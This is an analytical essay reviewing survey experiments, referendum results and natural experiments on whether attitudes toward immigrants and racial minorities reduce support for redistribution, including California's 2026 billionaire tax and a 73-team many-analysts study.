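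Neither side's official arguments against the other mention immigrants, race or undeserving recipients of health care, even though most of the money would have gone to health care and California's insurance programme for the poor has covered many immigrants without legal status. The opponents' closest target to an out-group was "French economists", whom they accused of using California for an experiment. This appeal targeted foreigners for designing the tax, not for benefiting from it. Supporters also targeted an out-group, billionaires who had donated to Trump.

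Ethnic and civil rights organisations were split on the tax. The California League of United Latin American Citizens supported it, while the state's Hispanic Chambers of Commerce opposed it. The state branch of the NAACP, a Black civil rights organisation, also opposed it, as Paviour reported in *California NAACP, Equality California, SF Dems Oppose Prop. 40’s Billionaire Tax*. CIPC, an immigrant-rights group, did mention immigrants in its *2026 Voter Guide* (2026), but as people whom a ban on wealth taxes would hurt.

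The official arguments show that the opposition had a respectable case that did not depend on group hostility, although campaigns often put their sharper messages in advertisements instead, and voters can think about immigrants without a prompt. A defeat at the polls is therefore poor evidence of an anti-solidarity effect unless someone has also measured what voters thought about the recipients.

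### Who voted against it, and what they approved instead

About half of voters with household incomes below $100,000 supported the tax, and nearly six in ten of those with higher incomes opposed it, according to ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026). Income mattered, but much less than the simplest version of the median voter model implies, since even a household earning $500,000 would have paid nothing. Age divided voters more. Most voters under 30 supported the tax, and about seven in ten aged 65 or over opposed it. Older people have more savings to worry about, though they also tend to be more conservative.

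Party mattered too. In an August poll reported by Fortune (2026), 80% of Republicans said they would vote no, while an overwhelming majority of Democrats and half of unaffiliated voters supported the tax. Some Republicans may have followed their party against their own interest. Robert Swonger, an independent who repairs car windows near Sacramento, gave ABC News a different reason. He wanted billionaires to have less money but did not believe taxing them would work.

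Proposition 3 passed, so voters were not refusing all taxes on the rich. It extended a tax that had been in place since 2012, taxed income instead of wealth, funded schools instead of health care, and had the teachers' union's support. It also faced much less opposition from billionaires. Any of these differences could explain the gap of nearly 12 points, so the comparison can't separate the effect of money from that of the tax's design.

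In 2026, voters in Washington upheld a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million, and voters in Colorado adopted higher rates for higher incomes. According to ABC News, those campaigns cost far less than California's. A 2020 vote in Illinois suggests that money is not the whole explanation. Governor J. B. Pritzker and the investor Ken Griffin each spent more than $50 million on opposite sides of a proposal for graduated income tax rates. The proposal lost by about 53% to 47%, almost the same margin as in California, after opponents warned that legislators would use it to raise taxes on the middle class.

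Swiss voters were much more hostile in November 2025, when 78% rejected a 50% tax on inheritances above 50 million francs after warnings that rich families would leave. California held one election on one tax, with an unusually rich group of opponents who could leave the state without leaving the country. A national tax would be harder to escape, as would a public fund that owned shares in AI companies, like the one proposed in the United States. Supporters of either would still have to win over voters who think politicians would waste the money.

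## Experiments: does mentioning an out-group lower support for redistribution?

A referendum result does not show whether voters had immigrants in mind. In a survey experiment, researchers prompt a random subset of respondents to think about an out-group, then ask everyone about taxes and benefits. Any difference between the two groups' answers must come from the prompt or from chance.

The anti-solidarity effect and identity switching both imply that mentioning an out-group should lower support for redistribution. If the main obstacles are instead donors, party programmes and distrust of the state, the mention should make little difference.

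### Two orders of questions in six countries

For *Immigration and Redistribution* (2023), Alesina, Miano and Stantcheva surveyed non-immigrants aged 18 to 69 in France, Germany, Italy, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States in early 2018. They reported a sample of 22,506. In *A Comment on Alesina, Miano and Stancheva (2023)*, Albrecht, Collins and colleagues (2023) found only 22,006 people in the data file, because the American sample was 4,000, not 4,500. They reproduced the estimated effects on redistribution exactly.

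Respondents answered one block of questions about how many immigrants there were, where they came from, how poor they were and how much they received in benefits. They answered another block about redistribution, which did not mention immigrants. The order of the blocks was random, so half of the respondents had just been thinking about immigrants when they reached the questions on redistribution.

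In the redistribution block, respondents used sliders to set income tax rates for four groups, from the top 1% to the bottom 50%. The rates together had to raise as much revenue as the government already collected. Respondents then divided the existing budget among seven areas. They could therefore make taxes more or less progressive, but they could not use these questions to ask for a smaller state.

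The block ended with a lottery for $1,000. Before learning whether they had won, respondents had to decide how much of the prize to give to charities for poor people, such as Feeding America.

In the immigration block, the average American thought legal immigrants made up 36% of the population, when the true figure was 10%. The average Italian guessed 26%, and the true figure there was also 10%. Confusion about who counts as an immigrant does not explain the American error, since all immigrants and their American-born children together made up only about 25% of the population. Paying respondents for accurate answers did not improve their guesses. About half of the Americans in an extra survey would give up part of a possible prize to learn the right answers, and those with the largest errors were less willing.

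The table below shows how answering the immigration questions first changed later answers. Alesina, Miano and Stantcheva do not express these changes in standard deviations, so the last column contains estimates based on the standard errors and sample sizes.

| Answer | Average without the reminder | Change after the reminder | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred tax rate for the top 1% | 37.1% | −1.9 points | −0.13 |
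| Preferred tax rate for the bottom 50% | 10.9% | +0.9 points | +0.09 |
| Share of the budget for social spending | 29.5% | −0.5 points | −0.06 |
| Share of the budget for education | 16.0% | +0.4 points | +0.07 |
| Called inequality a serious problem | 59% | −2.8 points | −0.06 |
| Gave more than the median amount to charity | 47% | −4.8 points | −0.10 |

For someone earning $1 million, the first change would mean about $19,000 less in tax. For someone in the bottom half earning $30,000, the second would mean about $270 more.

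These shifts are small. Alesina, Miano and Stantcheva call them economically significant, partly because the fall in the top rate respondents set equals about 90% of the gap between those on the left and those on the right. But that gap is only about two points. The gap was about 25 points on whether inequality is a serious problem, and the reminder's effect there was only 11% of it.

Support for education spending rose, so respondents did not turn against all public spending. They may have wanted immigrants' children to do well at school, or thought that people who arrive as adults gain little from schools. Thinking about taxes first did not change respondents' views of immigrants, which supports the idea that views of immigrants influence views of redistribution.

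### Why correct figures did not raise support

If people oppose redistribution because they greatly overestimate the number of immigrants, learning the true number should reduce their opposition. Alesina, Miano and Stantcheva tested this by showing some respondents one of three short videos before asking the questions.

The first video gave the true share of immigrants. It cut the average overestimate from 17 percentage points to 12 and raised the share of people who were almost exactly right from 4% to 27%. The second showed where immigrants came from, which reduced exaggerated guesses about the Middle East and North Africa. The third followed an immigrant woman through a day of long working hours and study at night. Of the people who watched it, 31% blamed immigrants' poverty on lack of effort, compared with 36% of those who saw no video.

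Neither factual video increased support for redistribution. Both lowered the preferred share of social spending by about half a point, although the effect of the second is only weakly significant. People who saw the third video gave nearly the same answers as people who saw no video, except that they wanted slightly more spent on education.

Alesina, Miano and Stantcheva attribute this partly to the fact that a video about immigrants also reminds people of immigrants. The factual videos also corrected beliefs that did not predict opposition to redistribution. Respondents' guesses about the number of immigrants had little to do with their views on redistribution, and those who thought immigrants were culturally distant wanted slightly more of it. The best predictor of opposition was the belief that immigrants take advantage of the welfare state. Support for redistribution was 0.11 standard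 deviations lower for each standard deviation increase in that belief. This is a correlation, and the direction of causation is uncertain, as it is with American views of race and welfare.

The story of the hard-working woman addressed the belief that mattered. When some of the American respondents answered again one to two weeks later, its effect on beliefs was almost unchanged, whereas the effect of learning the true share of immigrants had disappeared. But the story changed few minds, as the fall from 36% to 31% shows. Alesina, Miano and Stantcheva conclude that it offset only part of the drop in support caused by reminding people of immigration. The evidence that the offset was only partial is thin, because people who saw this video but had not yet answered the immigration questions showed no clear drop in support. The story may have fully offset the reminder contained in the video, or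 a short video may be a weaker reminder than a long block of questions.

The immigration block also asked loaded questions instead of just mentioning immigrants. It asked whether poor immigrants lacked effort, and whether "Mohammad", an immigrant, received more from the state than "John", an otherwise identical non-immigrant. Haselswerdt's *Social Welfare Attitudes and Immigrants as a Target Population* suggests that such content matters. It asked Americans about a social programme without saying who would benefit. A message that presented immigrants as a fiscal burden made people more likely to assume that the programme would help immigrants and not native-born Americans. A message about cultural or demographic change had no significant effect. Once people made that assumption, their views on immigration became an important predictor of whether they approved of the programme.

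A politician who complains about immigrants on benefits may therefore reduce support for welfare more than one who complains about their language or religion. This fits the argument about deservingness better than the argument that cultural conflict of any kind turns voters away from redistribution.

### What white Americans gave after learning who receives welfare

In *Race and Redistribution in the United States* (2022), Akesson, Hahn and colleagues ran two similar experiments on race with a total of 9,775 people. White respondents guessed that 38% of welfare recipients were Black, but the true figure was about 21%.

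The researchers wanted to give participants different figures without lying, so they used real statistics for recipients born in particular months. In the first experiment, some participants learned that 20% of recipients born in September were Black, and others learned that 26% of those born in October were. In the second, the figures were 8% for recipients born in December 1986 and 52% for those born in April 1987. The researchers explained where each figure came from and warned that it might not represent all recipients.

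Respondents could then donate a $100 prize they might win to a think tank that defends programmes for poor people or to one whose proposals would often cut welfare spending. The table shows what white respondents did.

| Share of recipients described as Black | Gave to the pro-welfare group | Gave to the anti-welfare group |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, 20% | 35.8% | 10.6% |
| First experiment, 26% | 33.2% | 13.6% |
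| Second experiment, 8% | 29.2% | 8.6% |
| Second experiment, 52% | 25.6% | 8.7% |

Of these differences, only the rise in anti-welfare giving in the first experiment and the fall in pro-welfare giving in the second are statistically significant. Both point towards an anti-solidarity effect. The two effects were about equally large, which is puzzling because a gap of 44 points between the figures should have mattered much more than a gap of six. In their 2026 journal article, Akesson and colleagues still concluded that both experiments show the effect. I trust the direction of the effect more than any estimate of how much each extra percentage point matters.

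The second experiment also tested question order among 1,330 white respondents who received no figures. Of those who estimated the racial mix of recipients before deciding on a donation, 25.3% gave to the pro-welfare group, compared with 30.2% of those who estimated it afterwards. This difference of 4.9 points, or about 0.11 standard deviations, is close to the effect on charitable giving in the six-country survey. It is only just statistically significant, but the survey's similar result for a different out-group makes chance a less likely explanation for either result.

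Accurate information again did not raise support. The 20% figure in the first experiment was nearly correct for the whole country, and people who saw it donated about as often as people who saw no figure. Akesson and colleagues suggest that the good news and the reminder of race cancelled each other out.

### Threats to white Americans' status

The sociologists Rachel Wetts and Robb Willer argued in *Privilege on the Precipice* (2018) that white Americans turn against welfare when they fear losing their position. They found in national survey data that white opposition to welfare grew relative to that of minorities from 2008, the year of the financial crisis and Barack Obama's election. In an experiment, white people who saw information suggesting that the white majority was rapidly shrinking became more opposed to welfare and more resentful towards minorities.

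Wetts and Willer then varied whom a programme was meant to help. White participants who felt threatened opposed programmes that mainly benefited minorities, but their support for programmes that mainly benefited white people was "almost identical" to that of unthreatened participants (quoted in Pacific Standard's *Fear of Coming Minority Status Drives White Opposition to Welfare*). This result fits the anti-solidarity effect better than identity switching, which should have lowered support for both kinds of programme.

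NPR's *Why more white Americans oppose government welfare programs* (2018) reports that the experiments used invented data. Some graphs showed white people becoming a minority, and others showed incomes falling for white people and rising for people of colour. Real news about demographic change is usually less stark, so its effect may be weaker.

Later experiments on status threat have had mixed or null results. In 2016, researchers ran five very similar experiments, with 3,076 people in all, to test whether news of a shrinking white majority made white Americans support Donald Trump. They found an effect in the first experiment, in January, but not in the next four.

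In July 2024, Engelhardt and colleagues had about 2,100 white Americans read about the declining white share of the population, of the electorate, or of actors and audiences, or about an unrelated topic. PsyPost's *White Americans do not feel threatened by demographic change, new study finds* reports that reading about the decline led participants to think that white people were losing status, but they hardly felt more threatened and their policy views did not become more conservative. Engelhardt told PsyPost that the results surprised the researchers.

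This is not an exact replication of Wetts and Willer, because the policy questions covered subjects such as abortion and border patrols. With roughly 525 people in each group, the margin of error is also about 0.12 standard deviations either way, so the experiment could have missed an effect as small as those in the six-country survey, but a large one is unlikely.

Question wording may also matter. In another study described by PsyPost, white people who felt that their group was losing in politics were less supportive of redistribution when the question explicitly compared white Americans with racial minorities. When the question asked about white Americans alone, the relationship was not significant.

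### When a reminder contains nothing new

A reminder may also stop working because everyone has already heard it. *Race, redistribution, and partisanship* (Ali, Beramendi and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with a panel of Americans during the pandemic. In October 2020, reading that COVID-19 had hit Black and Hispanic communities hardest lowered support for redistribution, mainly among Republicans. In March 2021, a stronger version of the message had no effect on Republicans. Among everyone else, it lowered support for taxes on wealth and income, but not for universal health insurance or a federal job guarantee.

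Ali and colleagues explain this with a model of how voters interpret a policy. Let π be the weight that a voter already puts on the idea that the policy is meant for minorities, from 0 to 1. A reminder raises this weight to

π + λ(1 − π),

where λ measures how much she learns from it. Suppose that λ is 0.5. A voter who starts at 0.2 moves to 0.6, but one who starts at 0.9 moves only to 0.95. The same message affects the first voter eight times as much, even if they feel exactly the same about minorities.

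In October 2020, a Republican government was paying for generous pandemic relief, so Republican voters could not be sure where their party stood. By March 2021, the party was openly opposing Joe Biden's relief programme, so they learned nothing new from the message. Ali and colleagues built the model to explain results they already had, so confirming it would require a new experiment.

If they are right, group feelings may be strong even when a reminder changes nothing. The voter who starts at 0.9 may already want much lower taxes because of who would benefit from redistribution. These experiments measure the effect of one more mention of an out-group, which can be much smaller than the total effect of attitudes towards that group. In 2018, even respondents who had not yet reached the immigration questions lived in countries where immigration was a major political issue, and Italy and Sweden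 were about to hold elections.

### Messages that might prevent the drop

Campaigners for redistribution could avoid the problem by talking about class. In *Racial Equality Frames and Public Policy Support* (2021), the political scientists Micah English and Joshua Kalla gave Americans either a neutral description of progressive policies, such as a $15 minimum wage, or an argument for them based on racial equality, class, or both. The racial argument lowered support. The class argument generally raised support the most across racial and political groups, and adding race did not make it more effective.

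The legal scholar Ian Haney López recommends a different mixture of race and class. He suggests accusing politicians of stirring up racial division so that the rich can profit, and asking people of all races to unite against them. In *Merge Left* (2019), he reports polling in which such messages did well against both racial fear appeals and economic messages that left race out.

The two results may be compatible. In their racial argument, English and Kalla tell white readers that other people will benefit, while Haney López tells them that someone is using race to cheat them. American industrial unions made an appeal similar to Haney López's in the 1930s, when they recruited Black and white workers together. But people can find a message convincing without changing their minds about a tax, so Haney López's polling is weaker evidence than an experiment that measures support for a policy.

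An appeal to shared nationality could also widen the group that people want to help. In an experiment published in 2007, the political scientist John Transue asked white Americans how close they felt either to their own ethnic group or to Americans in general. Those asked about Americans in general were more willing to pay higher taxes for minorities' education.

Appealing to national identity can unite citizens of different races, but it may leave out immigrants, whom many voters do not regard as part of the nation. In Shayo's model, national identity also makes poor people want less redistribution. Transue asked about a tax to help a particular minority, so his result does not rule out a fall in general support for redistribution.

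### Did anyone give up their own money?

Respondents in the six-country survey and in Akesson and colleagues' experiments made real commitments, but only with prizes they had not yet won. If one respondent in 4,000 wins $1,000, deciding to donate $100 of it costs each respondent 2.5 cents on average. Real commitments are still better evidence than opinions stated with no money at stake, because they give someone who wants to please the researcher a reason not to overstate her generosity.

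Giving less to charity is also the selfish choice. People who kept more of a possible prize after thinking about immigrants became less generous, but they sacrificed nothing to keep money away from immigrants. In the earlier worked example, a voter acts against her own income only if she puts a negative weight on the out-group. A fall in donations is just as consistent with a smaller positive weight.

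The closest case to voting against economic self-interest is the rise in anti-welfare donations in Akesson and colleagues' first experiment, where donors gave up part of a possible prize to support welfare cuts. The second experiment used much more extreme figures but found no such rise, although 42% of its white anti-welfare donors said that race had influenced their choice. A direct test would ask poor people to vote away a benefit they were about to receive, and none of these experiments did that.

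### From a survey answer to a vote

It is unknown whether the drop in support lasts. Respondents answered within minutes of the reminder, and the six-country follow-up covered beliefs about immigrants, not views on taxes. A campaign can repeat a message for months, which might make the effect last longer than it does in a survey, or might use it up early, as the model of Ali and colleagues implies.

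In an election, voters would also hear the other side's reply. Dennis Chong and James Druckman showed in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007) that people who hear equally strong arguments from both sides tend to stay close to their original opinions. Respondents given the immigration block got no opposing argument unless they had seen a video.

The results also don't show who changed their minds. If a reminder lowers support for a tax by five points in a sample that is half rich and half poor, support may have fallen by five points in both halves, or by ten points among the rich and not at all among the poor. In the second case, nobody has moved against their material self-interest.

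Alesina, Miano and Stantcheva compared respondents by politics, education, sex and type of work. The drop in support looked larger among right-wing people and people without degrees, but these differences were too uncertain to count as findings. Even the largest of these surveys was too small for precise comparisons between groups. If the effect differs between two halves of a sample by as much as the average effect, researchers need about four times as many people to detect that difference as to detect the average effect.

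A shift of a few points can still decide a close vote. California's billionaire tax would have passed if about three more voters in every hundred had supported it. The Arkansas minimum wage measure had 68% support and would still have won easily with five points less. For a national tax on AI wealth, the size of the initial majority may matter as much as the size of the anti-solidarity effect.

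## Real immigration and support for the welfare state

Reminding people of immigrants in a survey affects them for a few minutes. When refugees settle in a town, residents may meet them at schools and clinics for years, and may form a view of what they cost. Some researchers have therefore studied whether support for redistribution fell in places where immigration rose, and a few have also checked whether taxes and spending fell.

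### Why the effect could go either way

The anti-solidarity effect implies that support for redistribution should fall as immigrants become a larger share of the poor. But immigration can also make voters fear for their jobs and wages, and they may then support more redistribution as insurance. This is called the compensation effect, and other shocks can produce it too. Elsner and Concannon conclude that theory alone cannot settle which effect is larger.

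Even a voter with no feelings about immigrants has reasons to want both less redistribution and more. Suppose the median voter earns 45,000 and the mean income is 60,000. Immigrants earning 20,000 on average then arrive and become a tenth of the population. They pay the tax and receive the grant but cannot vote. Mean income falls to 56,000, so the same tax rate pays for a smaller grant, and the median voter wants less redistribution. Economists call this fiscal leakage. Now suppose she also sees a one-in-five chance that competition from immigrants will cut her pay to 30,000. Her expected income falls to 42,000, which gives her a reason to want more redistribution.

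| What the voter takes into account | Mean income | Income she expects | Tax she prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No immigration | 60,000 | 45,000 | 25% |
| Immigrants share the grant | 56,000 | 45,000 | 19.6% |
| Immigrants share the grant and she fears a pay cut | 56,000 | 42,000 | 25% |
| She fears a pay cut, but immigrants neither pay the tax nor get the grant | 60,000 | 42,000 | 30% |

The two forces happen to cancel out in the third row. A risk-averse voter would want more insurance than the table allows for. Elsner and Concannon note that immigration usually has small effects on natives' incomes, so the compensation effect may depend more on fear than on actual losses.

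Because of fiscal leakage, a fall in support for the welfare state after low-paid immigrants arrive is not necessarily evidence of hostility towards them. The leakage effect weakens once immigrants or their children can vote, because poorer voters shift the decisive vote towards higher taxes. In a model by Francesc Ortega that Elsner and Concannon describe, some low-paid natives accept unskilled immigration because they expect the immigrants' children to vote for benefits that the natives' own children will need.

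Contact between groups could also reduce the anti-solidarity effect. Schäuble and colleagues cite the psychologist Gordon Allport, who argued in the 1950s that people from different groups become less prejudiced when they meet under favourable conditions.

### Refugees in Swedish municipalities

Immigrants usually choose where to live. If they prefer places with generous benefits and residents who support those benefits, a simple comparison of towns will make immigration look harmless to the welfare state even if it isn't. Sweden reduced this problem between 1985 and 1994, when its Immigration Board assigned newly arrived refugees to municipalities under contracts with local governments. By 1991, 277 of 286 municipalities had agreed to take part.

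Dahlberg, Edmark and Lundqvist (2011), in *Ethnic Diversity and Preferences for Redistribution*, combined the placements with a survey that interviewed the same people at two consecutive elections. Respondents rated a proposal to reduce social benefits on a scale from 1 (very good) to 5 (very bad). Dahlberg and colleagues then estimated how much each person's answer changed as the share of immigrants in the municipality rose, using only the part of the rise that the placements predicted. They defined immigrants as citizens of Turkey and of countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

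Each additional percentage point of immigrants lowered support for benefits by 0.35 points on the five-point scale, with a margin of error from 0.04 to 0.65. The immigrant share rose by about 0.6 percentage points between elections, which implies a fall of roughly 0.2 points for the average respondent. A simple comparison that ignored the placement programme showed almost no relationship, so the finding depends entirely on the analysis that uses the programme.

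Support fell mainly among people who pay for benefits. In the highest of five income classes, it dropped by about 0.9 points for each percentage-point increase in the immigrant share, compared with only 0.1 points among everyone else. Blue-collar workers hardly changed their views. The 2012 journal version also reports a stronger effect among high earners. High earners already had a material interest in lower benefits, so even if the finding is correct, it does not show poor voters turning against their own interests.

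Fiscal leakage is an unlikely explanation for the Swedish result. The central government covered municipalities' costs for refugees for roughly the first three and a half years, so taxpayers across Sweden shared those costs whether or not refugees lived nearby. Dahlberg and colleagues concluded instead that native Swedes became less altruistic.

Changes of opinion between 1982 and 1985, before the placements Dahlberg and colleagues studied, did not predict where refugees would later go. The arrivals had no detectable effect on views about nuclear power or private health care, which they should not have influenced. About 40% of refugees had moved to another municipality within four years, mostly to the big cities, but leaving out Stockholm, Gothenburg and Malmö made little difference to the estimate. When the researchers left out the last election period, the estimate nearly tripled, to almost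 a full point on the scale. They thought the programme had worked more as intended in its early years, but the change could also mean that the estimate is unstable.

*Revisiting the Relationship between Ethnic Diversity and Preferences for Redistribution* (Nekby and Pettersson-Lidbom, 2015) found no evidence of an effect after correcting any one of three problems.

The first problem was the choice of question. The same survey included questions on shrinking the public sector and on giving immigrants more money to maintain their own culture. Neither showed a significant effect, and the estimate for the public sector was in the opposite direction. Nekby and Pettersson-Lidbom found nine survey questions in the original computer code, and only the one about social benefits gave a significant result. If nine unrelated questions each have a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least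 one is 37%. This overstates the problem a little, because the questions on nuclear power and private health care were included as checks that should show no effect. But another of the nine was about reducing income differences, which is a very direct measure of support for redistribution, and it showed no significant effect either.

They next objected to the sample. Dahlberg and colleagues used 1,917 people who had answered twice, out of 9,620 available responses. Some of this loss comes from the survey's design, in which only half of each sample carries over to the next election. But it left an average of about two respondents per municipality and election period, and none in a quarter of cases. Nekby and Pettersson-Lidbom argued that the full samples would represent the population better. The smaller sample does have the advantage of following the same people, which rules out the possibility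 that opinion changed only because different residents had moved in.

Nekby and Pettersson-Lidbom also disputed the refugee count, which was based on grants that the Immigration Board paid to municipalities. Some grants were paid long after the refugees had arrived, and some were for people outside the programme.

Dahlberg, Edmark and Lundqvist (2013) replied, under the same title as their article, to a 2012 version of the critique, in which Nekby and Pettersson-Lidbom had argued for counting the refugees municipalities contracted to take instead of those they received. In 2015, Nekby and Pettersson-Lidbom maintained their main conclusion and warned against drawing strong conclusions from the programme until someone collects records of where each refugee was placed. The Swedish result is weak support for the anti-solidarity effect, mainly because the effect appears in answers to one question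 but not in answers to others that should also have changed.

### American cities that cut taxes

In *Gifts of the Immigrants, Woes of the Natives* (2020), Marco Tabellini (not the co-author of *Identity Politics*) studied what governments did, as well as what voters wanted, in American cities between 1910 and 1930. The First World War and the immigration laws of the 1920s reduced arrivals from some European countries far more than from others. Cities whose earlier immigrants came from the most affected countries lost more of their expected newcomers, and Tabellini used this difference to estimate the effect of immigration.

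Cities that received more immigrants cut taxes and public spending. They also elected more conservative members of Congress, who were more likely to support restrictions on immigration. Yet immigration had raised employment among the native-born and helped local industry grow. Natives had few losses for the state to insure, so any compensation effect would have been small. The reaction was stronger where immigrants were culturally more distant from natives, which is hard to explain by economic competition.

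This is the best evidence that immigration can reduce what a government does, not just the support for it that people express in surveys. But city governments at that time spent mostly on services such as schools, policing and sewers, and there was no national pension or unemployment insurance to cut. Voters may defend benefits they already receive more firmly than services that a growing city has yet to build.

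### The refugees of 2015–16

In 2015, more than 1.3 million people applied for asylum in the European Union for the first time, many of them from Syria, Afghanistan and Iraq. Schäuble and colleagues compared 172 regions in 16 European countries before and after these arrivals. They classed a region as highly exposed if it received more than three asylum seekers per 1,000 inhabitants in 2015 and 2016. To measure support for redistribution, they used the European Social Survey, in which respondents rated the statement "the government should take measures to reduce differences in income levels" from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). The survey was conducted every two years.

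Average support fell from 3.92 in 2010–14 to 3.86 in 2016–18. The fall was smaller in the regions highly exposed to refugees, whereas it should have been larger there if refugees had caused it.

| Comparison | Effect of high exposure on support (five-point scale) |
|---|---|
| Between all regions, including regions in different countries | +0.17 to +0.19 |
| Between regions of the same country | about +0.05 |
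| Same country, with high exposure starting at two per 1,000 | −0.01 to −0.02 |

The first row is clearly different from zero, the second only marginally, and the third not at all. Each row gives a range because Schäuble and colleagues ran every comparison twice, with a different measure each time of how well off the respondents were.

The design assumes that support would have followed the same path in both groups of regions if the refugees had not come. Support did move closely together in the two groups from 2010 to 2014. Schäuble and colleagues also ran the analysis as if the refugees had arrived in 2014, which should show no effect. Three of the four versions of this test found none, and the fourth found a small one of about 0.07.

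The assumption is hardest to defend for the first row of the table. Nearly every region of Germany, Hungary, Sweden and Finland counted as highly exposed, so the comparison is partly between those countries and the rest of Europe. Anything else that raised support for redistribution in those four countries after 2015 would look like an effect of refugees. Schäuble and colleagues prefer to compare regions within a country, which avoids this problem but leaves few useful comparisons.

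The numbers of asylum seekers are partly estimates too. Regional figures existed only for 2016, so Schäuble and colleagues assumed that each region's share of its country's asylum seekers was the same in other years. Official figures for 2018 from Germany, Sweden and Spain were close to the estimates.

Even with these limits, the result is hard to reconcile with a fall as large as the one in Sweden. If support fell by 0.35 points for each percentage-point rise in the immigrant share, three more asylum seekers per 1,000 people would lower it by about 0.1 points. The within-country estimate is +0.05, with a margin of error that includes zero but not −0.1. However, the two studies measured different attitudes. A Swede can want lower benefits and still want smaller income differences, and a welfare chauvinist can strongly agree that the government should reduce inequality while hoping that immigrants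 get nothing.

Schäuble and colleagues recognised that the compensation effect could be hiding a loss of solidarity if poorer natives who feared competition for benefits wanted more redistribution while richer natives wanted less. To check, they repeated the analysis for people with above-average incomes and again found no extra fall in the highly exposed regions. In the comparison of regions within a country, though, the estimate was close to zero for this richer group and about +0.13 for people with below-median incomes. Relative to less exposed regions, support therefore held steady among those who would pay for redistribution and rose among those who might need it. A compensation effect would produce this pattern, but contact with refugees could also have made poorer residents more generous.

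### Seventy-three teams with the same data

Studies of different countries and decades could disagree because immigration has different effects in different places. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) removed this source of disagreement by giving 73 teams, 161 researchers in all, the same international survey data and asking them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies.

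The data came from the International Social Survey Programme and covered 31 countries in up to five years between 1985 and 2016. Respondents answered six questions about whether the government should be responsible for providing jobs, health care, pensions, housing and help for the unemployed, and for reducing income differences. The organisers also supplied each country's share of immigrants in the population (the stock) and net migration (the flow).

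Every team first reproduced part of an earlier study to become familiar with the data. Each team then designed the analysis it thought best and submitted its plan before running it. Everyone who finished became a co-author regardless of what they found, which removed the usual incentive to produce a striking result.

The 71 teams delivered 1,253 estimates. A little more than half were not statistically distinguishable from zero. In about a quarter, immigration significantly reduced support, and in 17% it significantly increased support. The teams also gave a total of 89 conclusions, with sixteen teams reaching separate ones for the stock and the flow.

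| Verdict on the claim that immigration reduces support | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 54 | 61% |
| Supported | 23 | 26% |
| Not testable with these data | 12 | 13% |

To find out why the teams disagreed, Breznau and colleagues recorded 107 choices that at least three teams had made, such as which countries to include and which statistical method to use. The main choices explained only 2.6% of the variation in the estimates. The researchers' expertise and prior beliefs explained at most another 1.2%, and 95% remained unexplained. No two analyses were identical, so the results probably depended on combinations of small decisions that few people would think to report.

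Tens of thousands of people answered the survey, but immigration varied only between countries and years, so 31 countries in five years provide at most 155 cases to compare. Adding or dropping a few of them can change the result.

In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, Per Engzell (2023) objected that the teams had tested several hypotheses instead of one. Immigration might reduce support for unemployment benefits but not for pensions, and a sudden inflow might matter even if a long-settled minority does not. In *Reply to Engzell*, Breznau and Rinke (2023) answered that they wanted to see what happens when researchers get a claim and data that seem suitable for testing it, as they often do, rather than to find the best test of the hypothesis.

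Engzell's point makes the disagreement less alarming, but it does not support the original claim. If immigration strongly reduced support for the welfare state in general, most of these questions should have shown it. About four-fifths of the estimates also fell within a band roughly an eighth of a standard deviation wide, so teams that reached opposite conclusions were often disagreeing about small effects.

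### Whether the researchers' politics mattered

Before the teams began, the organisers asked each researcher whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, used these answers to classify 31 of the 71 teams as pro-immigration, nine as anti-immigration and the rest as moderate.

The average estimates hardly differed. Pro-immigration teams found that immigration raised support by 0.014 standard deviations, and anti-immigration teams found that it lowered support by 0.019. The gap grew to 0.085 when Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the teams' size, experience and academic disciplines. Anti-immigration teams also reported a significant fall in support in 12% of their estimates, compared with 3% for pro-immigration teams.

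Five choices accounted for about two-thirds of the adjusted gap:

- whether to combine the six questions into one score;
- whether to measure the stock of immigrants or the flow;
- whether to allow for differences between countries and years with a multilevel model;
- whether to use every country;
- whether to include the 2016 survey.

Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations that gave the most negative results, and only pro-immigration teams used those that gave the most positive ones. Other participants, who rated the designs without seeing the results or team names, gave the moderate teams the highest ratings.

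Breznau's earlier study had found no effect of the teams' ideology because it held their choices constant, which hides any effect that ideology has through those choices. Similarly, researchers who control for a voter's ideology when they measure the effect of her income hide any effect that income has through ideology.

In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) reproduced the numbers but attributed the gap to how Borjas and Breznau had classified disciplines. Four teams each had a classification that no other team shared, so the regression's adjustment for discipline absorbed each team's average result and kept it from affecting the comparison between ideologies. Their 80 estimates contradicted the claim of bias. With a different classification that kept these teams in the comparison, the effect was no longer statistically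 significant.

The blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* cites a further test by Auspurg and Brüderl, in which 81 of 84 versions of the analysis showed no significant effect of ideology. Borjas and Breznau had run 883 versions and found an effect in 88% of them, though they used a looser standard of significance. In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) called the claim of a coding error "simply false" and saw no reason to change their conclusions.

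The association is weak evidence of bias because it is nearly absent from the raw data, depends on how one codes disciplines and involves only nine anti-immigration teams. It is also unclear which result a biased researcher would want. A reader commenting under the blog post pointed out that some libertarians favour immigration partly because they hope it will reduce support for social programmes. The average effect was tiny in all three kinds of team, so political bias could not be hiding a large effect that the teams would otherwise have agreed on.

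### Presence, publicity and budgets

The survey experiments found a small drop in support when people had just been thinking about immigrants, but in the European regions that took in the most refugees, support fell no more than it did elsewhere. Both results can be right, because the experiments changed how much people thought about immigrants but not how many lived nearby. The regional study compared places where the number of refugees differed but people thought about immigrants to a similar degree, since people all over Europe saw the arrivals of 2015 on the news. If that coverage lowered support equally in every region of a country, comparing its regions would not reveal the drop.

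The fall in average support from 3.92 to 3.86 would fit this explanation, but it is weak evidence. Support may have fallen because economies were recovering from the euro crisis, and after adjusting for income and other factors, the fall was significant in only one of Schäuble and colleagues' two versions.

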